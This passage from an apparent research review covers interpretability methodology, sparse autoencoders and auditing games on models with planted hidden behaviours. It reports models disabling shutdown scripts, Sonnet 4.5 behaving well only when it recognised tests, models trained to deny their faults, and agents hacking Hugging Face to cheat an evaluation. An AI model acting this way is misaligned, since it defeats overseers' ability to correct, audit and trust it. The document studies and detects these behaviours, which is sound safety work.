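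- **Equivalence.** On random prompts, the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- **Independence.** After a knockout of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should make a difference.

The two built-in circuits passed every test. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only the minimality test. The Mary-and-John circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, without making either less faithful.

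The equivalence test is strict, since a circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail it. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Their discoverers had clearly found a real part of the model's mechanism, but had not established exactly which connections belong to it.

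### A dead salmon and networks with random weights

A high score is hard to interpret unless we know what score the same method gives when there is nothing to find. Craig Bennett and colleagues demonstrated this in neuroscience in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations.

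The analysis tested many places and did not correct for the number of tests. If a scan of a dead fish has 10,000 independent measuring points and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 500 will look significant.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights and found that some heat maps still looked plausible. Such maps may follow the outlines in the picture, as the edge filters in the earlier benchmark did, and contain little information about what the network learned.

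Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's activations, such as whether a film review is positive, have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested probes on BERT, an early language model from Google, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did clearly better than guessing, but none of their results was statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. A network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative.

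The comparison can weaken a finding without eliminating it. Earlier researchers had reported that language models represent the locations of places. In a small model called Pythia-160m, a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the word vectors before any layer had processed them. Passing these vectors through random layers lowered the figure to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The probe did significantly better on the final layers of the trained model than on random ones. The model therefore learns something about geography in its layers, but much less than the probe's score would suggest.

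A 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as combinations of supposedly meaningful features, also produced apparently interpretable features for random networks.

Causal abstraction is a more demanding method, but its results also depend on an assumption. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. The researcher then changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. Intuitively, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. Most studies allow only linear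 maps, on the assumption that models store information in that form. Under item iv of Haufe's list, a supplier would have to state this assumption, because without it a match is not evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

### Why 20 random networks are enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, and give each result a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. The p-value is

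$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}.$$

If the trained network scores better than all 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is because, if training made no difference to the score, the trained network would rank first by chance one time in 21. Prediction intervals use the same reasoning about ranks.

A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks. If one of them matches the trained network, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of BERT also has to correct for 12 tests, or risk the kind of false positive found in the salmon study. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 12, which raises the requirement to about 240 random networks.

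Comparing against random networks usually takes little extra compute, because they don't need training. Researchers can also use other controls, such as randomising only one block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained version of the model. They should report which one they chose, because each rules out a different explanation. With a partly trained model, for example, they can check whether a feature was already present early in training.

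A network with fully random weights is often a poor control for circuits. It can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so a circuit has no such behaviour to reproduce. The random circuits that Shi and colleagues drew from the trained model are a more informative comparison.

Passing either kind of test shows only that a result depends on something the network learned or on the particular components chosen. A different explanation might pass just as easily.

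### When two circuits fit equally well

To deal with rival explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers make three choices explicit:

- the questions that people should be able to answer with the explanation, and how much weight each question gets;
- the explanations they will consider, such as all possible circuits or all linear probes;
- the measure of error for a wrong answer.

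The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the lowest average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn according to the weights and $D$ is the error measure. If exactly one explanation has the lowest error, the explanation is identifiable. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can go wrong:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
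|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A search on 100 new prompts returns a different circuit | Repeat the analysis on several samples and report the spread |
| Misspecification | The search considers only single neurons, but the behaviour depends on combinations | Report how much error the best explanation leaves |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits fit equally well | Report both, or find a question that separates them |
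| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a fact from a layer, and the researchers conclude that the layer computes it | Compare with a random network, or make the smaller claim |

A small example in the paper shows that more data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. A network has one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, that each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals $X$. One proposed circuit is A alone, and another is B alone. To test each proposal, we set the component outside the circuit to zero.

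| Situation | Real network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every proposal is perfect in the first two rows, which are the only ones an ordinary faithfulness test covers. Ablating one component at a time would mislead us in a different way. Switching off either A or B alone has no effect because the other still works, so we might conclude that neither matters. Researchers have found backup pathways like this in real language models.

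The last two rows rule out the alternatives to the circuit with both components. Adding questions can eliminate explanations that fit perfectly, but it can never introduce new ones. In this example, though, we knew which components to force. In a large network, where a backup may operate only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which experiment will reveal it.

The choice of prompts matters for the same reason. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a neuron that leads a translation model to use the masculine Spanish article for "the doctor". If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron might be responding to the profession or to the person being male. Only a response to the profession would suggest a biased assumption, and testing more sentences about male doctors would not reveal which it is.

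In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations for trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and on average 536 ways to assign logical roles to the neurons in each. When they increased the width of the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logical function had several.

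These totals probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the explanations are nearly the same. For one network, the paper lists four logical formulas that fit, but two of them place the same steps in the same neurons with "true" and "false" swapped. Other differences are real, since either of two neurons in that network could be the one that computes "at least one input is 1", like A and B in the example above.

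Language models are also very different from these toy networks. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, and a language model learns a huge number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. In a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

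Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how networks learn to combine operations such as rearrangements. A third study, which used compact proofs to compare the two explanations, showed that each was partly right.

### Three rungs of causal claim

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

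| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attacks |
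| Counterfactual | For a particular prompt that got past the model's defences, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this run | The same change works on other prompts |

The first rung compares $p(y \mid h)$ with $p(y)$, where $y$ is refusal and $h$ the activations. The second compares $p(y \mid \text{do}(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$, where "do" means the experimenter sets the activations to $\tilde{h}$. The difference matters because something earlier in the network, such as a representation of violent language, might cause both the activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal even if changing them had no effect on it.

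Activation patching is on the second rung of the causal ladder. It can show that changing a set of components is sufficient to change the output, but not that those components are necessary or the only mechanism, since another pathway might have the same effect.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without extra supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrow question about a single prompt, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. It is still difficult to decide what to hold fixed and to rule out every other pathway.

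*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a well-supported claim can still fall short. It examines how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating five attention heads typically made the right answer about 6.5 times less likely and did much less damage on other kinds of prompt. A probe could read task information from the heads. For the most important head, restoring its original activation on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Given this evidence, many researchers would say that this head specifies which operation the model performs.

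If the activation carries an instruction to add, moving it from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to add. The move made the addition answer about 3.4 times more likely, but in a control where both prompts used the same operation, the corresponding answer became about 3.8 times more likely. The activation seems to have carried general information about the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

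Across the three models Quirke tested, no head passed the transfer test cleanly. The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke doesn't conclude that transferable instructions are absent. They might be in other components, or the method might fail to detect them when the new prompt explicitly asks for something else. In a check of the method, a known task signal worked when the prompt left the task open but failed when the prompt stated the opposite task.

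### Two audits of published claims

Joshi and colleagues also checked how often papers describe their results in language from a higher rung than their methods reach. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of AI models and recorded the rung of each claim's method and wording. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method (95% confidence interval 44% to 63%). In a typical case, a paper describes a patching experiment as having found "the circuit". In papers on circuit discovery, the average share of such claims was 64%. These claims were as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so the limited space in abstracts doesn't explain them.

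The figure depends heavily on the labeller. When seven language models classified the same claims with identical instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66%. Opus 4.5 itself found only 42% this time. Joshi and colleagues describe 47% to 54% as the robust range, but that range only accounts for different ways of treating a few conventional phrases. A range of one third to two thirds would be safer. The sample of papers also wasn't random.

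The percentage also depends on how the audit classifies single words. It placed "encodes" on the top rung, so a paper that used a probe and wrote that a model "encodes" grammar got the largest possible gap. Yet Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, on the bottom rung. Specialists can read the verb both ways, and a regulator could too. This ambiguity supports their case for clearer language, but it makes the percentage hard to interpret. They also stress that the audit measures wording, not whether the findings are reliable. One paper with gaps reported results that several other groups have replicated.

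Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the assumptions under which an experiment would single out the claimed mechanism. They read ten well-known papers in full and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions. Six papers discussed them in part and four not at all. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true.

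Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. But they read only the abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract has no room for such a section. The result of zero in 30 was therefore almost inevitable and adds little to the first audit. The two coders also agreed on only 57% of papers about whether the abstract partly disclosed assumptions. The ten full papers are still the best evidence, and they show that the omission occurs in prominent work but not how common it is.

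### What Lin and Liu would have researchers disclose

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state what they must assume to get it. They propose five rules:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. For a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
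4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions failed.

They apply the rules to the Mary-and-John circuit and identify three assumptions. The evidence in the last column comes from later studies.

| Assumption | What would count against it | Evidence |
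|---|---|---|
| The circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task | The rest of the model still carries relevant information after a knockout | The circuit failed the independence test of Shi and colleagues |
| Patching does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant | Patching an unrelated part of the activation has the same effect | Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen when researchers patch part of an activation |
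| The score captures the behaviour | Another reasonable score gives a different ranking of components | Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can do this |

The first assumption in the table has failed a test, so "the circuit for this task" should become "a group of heads that accounts for much of the model's performance on this task". The weaker claim is still an interesting discovery, and it is less likely to mislead someone who wants to switch the behaviour off.

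Joshi and colleagues' checklist overlaps with these rules but also has lines for the alternatives a study did not rule out and for the models and prompts to which the result applies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers who find several equally good explanations should report all of them instead of picking one. These proposals are stricter than Haufe's item iv, under which a supplier must state assumptions but need not test them.

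Any such list can turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real tests from perfunctory statements, which works only if reviewers know the methods well. Lan and colleagues suggest an open platform where researchers collect replications and failed results and gradually turn them into guidelines. They also warn that a study that passes a checklist may still be wrong.

### Objections

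All three proposals leave room for exploratory work, which strict rules could discourage researchers from publishing. Lin and Liu's rules apply only to causal language, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts studies that generate hypotheses instead of testing them. This exemption is sensible as long as it ends when someone relies on the result. A researcher may publish a tentative circuit without a control comparison, but a supplier would need one before recommending the same circuit for checking a hospital's model.

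Preferring the simpler circuit, as scientists routinely do with rival theories, will sometimes help, but it can also rule out the correct circuit. In the network with components A and B, the circuits with A alone and B alone are equally simple, and both are simpler than the correct one. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. Relying on simplicity is also an assumption about how networks work, and researchers can state it like any other.

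*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the complexity of probes and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies. This answers some researchers' expectation that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework. Researchers introduced the remedies one method at a time, and a common framework would make it easier to notice where they are still missing.

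The most practical objection is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it works. Physicists, for example, accept two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one set of tests may not carry over to new situations unless the tests have ruled out the explanations that would fail there. Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on the stated purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the output of the network with components A and B can use either circuit. But an engineer who wants to disable the behaviour but knows only about circuit A will switch off A and find that the network behaves exactly as before.

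## Sparse autoencoders and alignment audits tested on practical tasks

Two leading interpretability teams have shifted towards research with practical uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure whether its tools help to solve them. Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

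Both teams in effect put fitness for purpose first. The most demanding tests of this idea have involved sparse autoencoders, on which the field spent a great deal of effort, and audits of language models with planted faults.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

Nanda and colleagues start a project from a "North Star", a useful aim such as finding the hidden goals of a powerful future AI system. Because nobody can test that today, they choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the North Star. For example, they might train a model to pursue a known goal and see whether researchers who haven't been told the goal can find it. They consider a proxy good if success on it would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star.

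A proxy task can also test whether a researcher understands a model's behavior. If she thinks she knows why a model deceives users, she can predict that a small change to the prompt will stop the deception, and then try the change.

The team also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals. In later tests by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with this wording,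 so the explanation doesn't hold for every model.

Nanda and colleagues say they were disappointed by progress in reverse-engineering. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and use other software, and backup pathways like those in the last section make experimental results hard to interpret.

Lindsey's reasons are partly different. Anthropic's team worries that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, reading a model's reasoning, the simple method that worked on Gemini, will fail more often, and there will be fewer good alternatives to tools that examine a model's internals.

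### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a direction in the space of activations and ideally stands for one concept. In a common version, the autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $f$ and then into a reconstruction $\hat{h}$:

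$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so that only a few of them describe any given activation.

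Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for "dogs", (0, 1) for "French" and (0.6, 0.8) for "French poodles". Then 3 times "dogs" plus 4 times "French" reconstructs the activation (3, 4) perfectly, and so does 5 times "French poodles". The training penalty is lower for the second description because its feature strengths add up to 5 instead of 7. But an autoencoder without a "French poodles" entry would use the other two concepts, and its score would not show which description matches the model's computation.

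Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that larger autoencoders contain features that smaller ones miss, and that features can often be broken down into other features. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Nanda and colleagues also note that larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error.

Researchers usually report a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, how few features are active at once, and how readable the features are. To measure readability, they often have a language model describe a feature from examples and then test whether the description predicts when the feature is active. Autoencoders can produce apparently readable features even for networks with random weights.

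Another problem with the average readability score is that it gives rare and frequent features equal weight, as DeepMind's Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out in 2025. An autoencoder could have 990 readable features, each active on one word in 10,000, and 10 unreadable ones, each active on half of all words. The usual average would count 99% of its features as readable, even though about 98% of the features active on a typical word would be unreadable.

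Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and regret not using proxy tasks sooner. A perfect reconstruction would have been an obvious success, but they had no way to tell how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about a separate study, likewise warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

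### Comparisons with simple baselines

Smith and colleagues tested whether autoencoders help detect prompts from users with harmful intent. They compared a baseline linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a probe that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the second probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

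The probes were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. The test set also included disguised harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous-sounding text.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost relevant information.

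Smith and colleagues leave open why this happened. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working as designed. Or the model may have such a concept, and the autoencoder failed to learn it. Either way, a hospital or company that wants to detect harmful requests would be better off with the linear probe, which is also cheaper.

The autoencoder did help in one respect, because its features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison. They admit that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets.

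In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels. Probes that used autoencoders performed best on some datasets but did not consistently beat the alternatives. Autoencoders also seemed promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this happened repeatedly. Early results favored autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to build a strong baseline.

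Most of the earlier successes had not been tested this way. Kantamneni and colleagues list several, such as removing bias from a classifier. They note that each study examined a single example and that some used more rigorous baselines than others.

In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark on which autoencoders were also not competitive at detecting concepts or at steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than any method that changed the activations.

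Nanda and colleagues cite a study in which sparse autoencoders seemed better than other methods at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data were only in English. Smith and colleagues don't regard a poor result on any single task as strong evidence against autoencoders, since nobody knows yet which tasks suit them best. They are more concerned that it has been so hard to find cases where autoencoders clearly outperform good baselines.

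A model's individual neurons, which need no extra training, may be able to do some of the same tasks as autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. A supplier who recommends an autoencoder should therefore compare it with individual neurons as well as with probes.

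### Searching for unknown concepts

Defenders of autoencoders can object that most of these comparisons measured the wrong thing, since someone who can already label examples of harmful intent doesn't need a dictionary of concepts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, makes this argument. DeepMind's team reached much the same conclusion. Nanda said in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are "actually pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

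A company might have 10,000 complaints about its chatbot and not know what they have in common. It could run the conversations through an autoencoder, rank the features by how much more often they are active in the complaints than in other conversations, and read the descriptions of the top 50. If one of them is "legal threats", the company can collect examples, train a linear probe and check whether the pattern is real. A wrong lead would waste some time, but no decision depends on the feature itself.

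Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones are different purposes under item i of Haufe's list, and the same autoencoder can suit one and be a poor choice for the other. Autoencoders are best suited to discovering unknown concepts, but missing features are also most harmful there. An engineer who wants to detect a known concept will soon notice that the dictionary lacks it, whereas someone looking for unknown concepts, like the scientist in Subhash and colleagues' example, won't.

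The claim that autoencoders are good at discovery should also be tested against a baseline. A language model could read a few hundred of the complaints and suggest what they have in common, probably at a lower cost. A fair test would plant unusual patterns in the data, give both methods the same budget and count how many patterns each finds. Auditing games apply this kind of test to whole models.

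### The first auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and other teams, who don't know what the fault is, try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automatic graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it.

Three of four teams found the hidden objective. These three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, ordinary questioning and searches of the training data.

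The result is weak evidence that auditors need access to a model's internals. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, that team would be the one with restricted access a quarter of the time. The teams with access to the parameters also had access to the data. Nanda and colleagues point out that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" (a search for text by its meaning). They praise the study but doubt that its methods would work on a real hidden goal, for which there may be no such documents.

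In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later tested AI agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a new tool they developed, which translates activations into ordinary sentences, did better than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed even without access to the training data, so searching that data can't explain those successes. Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training.

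### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A game with one model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country.

The team planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. It trained some models on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. The team then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when questioned, again using two methods. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

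The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used whatever extra tool it had, and finally submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model and tool. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Needs access to internals | Success rate |
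|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Automatically varied text completions | No | 58.0% |
| Automatically varied user messages | No | 53.2% |
| Automatically varied openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts, ran them and gave the agent the answers. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so much of the gain came from trying a variety of prompts.

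Tools that examine a model's internals helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the simpler training against confessions, but hardly changed it on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, which is disappointing because they are supposed to be good at finding unknown concepts.

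Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools whose output contained good clues often didn't improve the agent's success. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, sometimes it couldn't distinguish the clues from noise, and sometimes it noticed the evidence but didn't draw the right conclusion. This is another case where a tool gave correct information but wasn't fit for its purpose, this time with an AI as the user. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might get more out of the same tools. If so, a supplier would have to state under item v which agent achieved the reported success rate.

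### Controls and error bars for an audit

The best tool's 58% success rate depends heavily on the mix of models tested, and a different mix could have made the tool look excellent or almost useless. On models that had learned from documents, it succeeded 86.6% or 82.6% of the time, depending on the training against confessions. These models make up half of the 56, so its average on the other half must have been only about 31%.

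The results are also less precise than the number of runs may suggest. Each tool had 56 × 16 = 896 runs, but these involve only 14 behaviours, some far easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent identified a hidden preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64. If success rates typically vary by 30 percentage points from one behaviour to another, the standard error for new behaviours is $30/\sqrt{14}$, or about 8 points, compared with 1.6 points for a rate of 35.5% if all 896 runs were independent.

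Comparisons between tools are more precise because every tool was tested on the same behaviours, but small differences can still depend on a single behaviour. Petri's summaries scored 4.6 points below ordinary chat, but the gap would be about 2.2 points without the animal welfare models. The two best tools that use internals each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. If we ignore ties, a tool with no effect would do at least that well about 40% of the time.

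The ten guesses need a control. Flattery is such a common fault in chatbots that an agent might guess it for any model, without having learned anything from its investigation. One control would be to count how often the agent's ten guesses include each of the 14 behaviours when it investigates the original Llama model. An agent that knew the list of behaviours could name ten of them and include the right one 71% of the time without looking at the model.

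The success rate also doesn't count false alarms, since every model in the benchmark has a planted fault. Suppose a company audits 100 models, five of which have a serious hidden fault, and the tool performs as well as it did on AuditBench. The agent would list 1,000 suspicions that include about three of the five faults, and someone would have to tell those three from the other 997. To show that a tool is fit for approving or rejecting models, a supplier would have to test it on sound models too, as Adebayo and colleagues did when they tested heat maps for detecting planted image shortcuts.

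### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The best tool's success rate fell from about 85% on document-trained models to 31% on conversation-trained models, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from these results. If a tool's performance doesn't carry over from one way of planting a fault to another, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to faults nobody planted.

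Planted faults are also artificial in ways that could make them easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that simple techniques can sometimes reveal what a model learned from such documents, because the extra training was narrow. The fault is also the last thing the model learned, and the auditor knows there is one. A fault that arises in ordinary training may develop gradually from millions of examples, alongside the model's other abilities.

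Nanda and colleagues think models with planted faults are far from perfect but good enough for useful projects. For exploratory research they prefer real examples, because a model built for an experiment can have quirks that won't generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the fidelity of proxies among the open problems.

Some tests use real faults, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies such cheating and has built probes that detect it. Reward hacking is a better proxy for real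 faults than a planted loyalty because it develops without anyone intending it.

With real faults, however, researchers can usually count the ones their tool found but not the ones it missed, so they can't calculate a success rate. Developers could partly fix this by keeping old versions of models whose faults were discovered only after release. Auditors who don't know about these faults could then examine the old versions with and without the tool. This sample would still leave out faults that nobody has discovered, but testing on it would be much closer to the intended use than testing on invented loyalties.

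### Audits of models before release

Frontier developers already use these tools in their own assessments. Nanda and colleagues' most prominent example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Lindsey's team computed the difference between the activations for a prompt about being in a test and those for a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

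Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector, despite years of work on them. The audit also shows how useful a tool can be without fully explaining the model. The intervention showed the auditors that the earlier 0% was misleading.

The 8% would be the rate of misalignment in real use if subtracting the vector only removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested. But the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the measured misalignment. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened here, but they say researchers need to check for it. One useful control is to add equally strong vectors unrelated to tests, since any large disturbance might make a model behave worse.

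The rate also depends on the choice of vector, since several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it behave worse. Under item ii, the developer should therefore describe the 8% as the rate under a particular intervention. It shows that Sonnet can misbehave despite the 0% result, but it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet misbehaves with customers.

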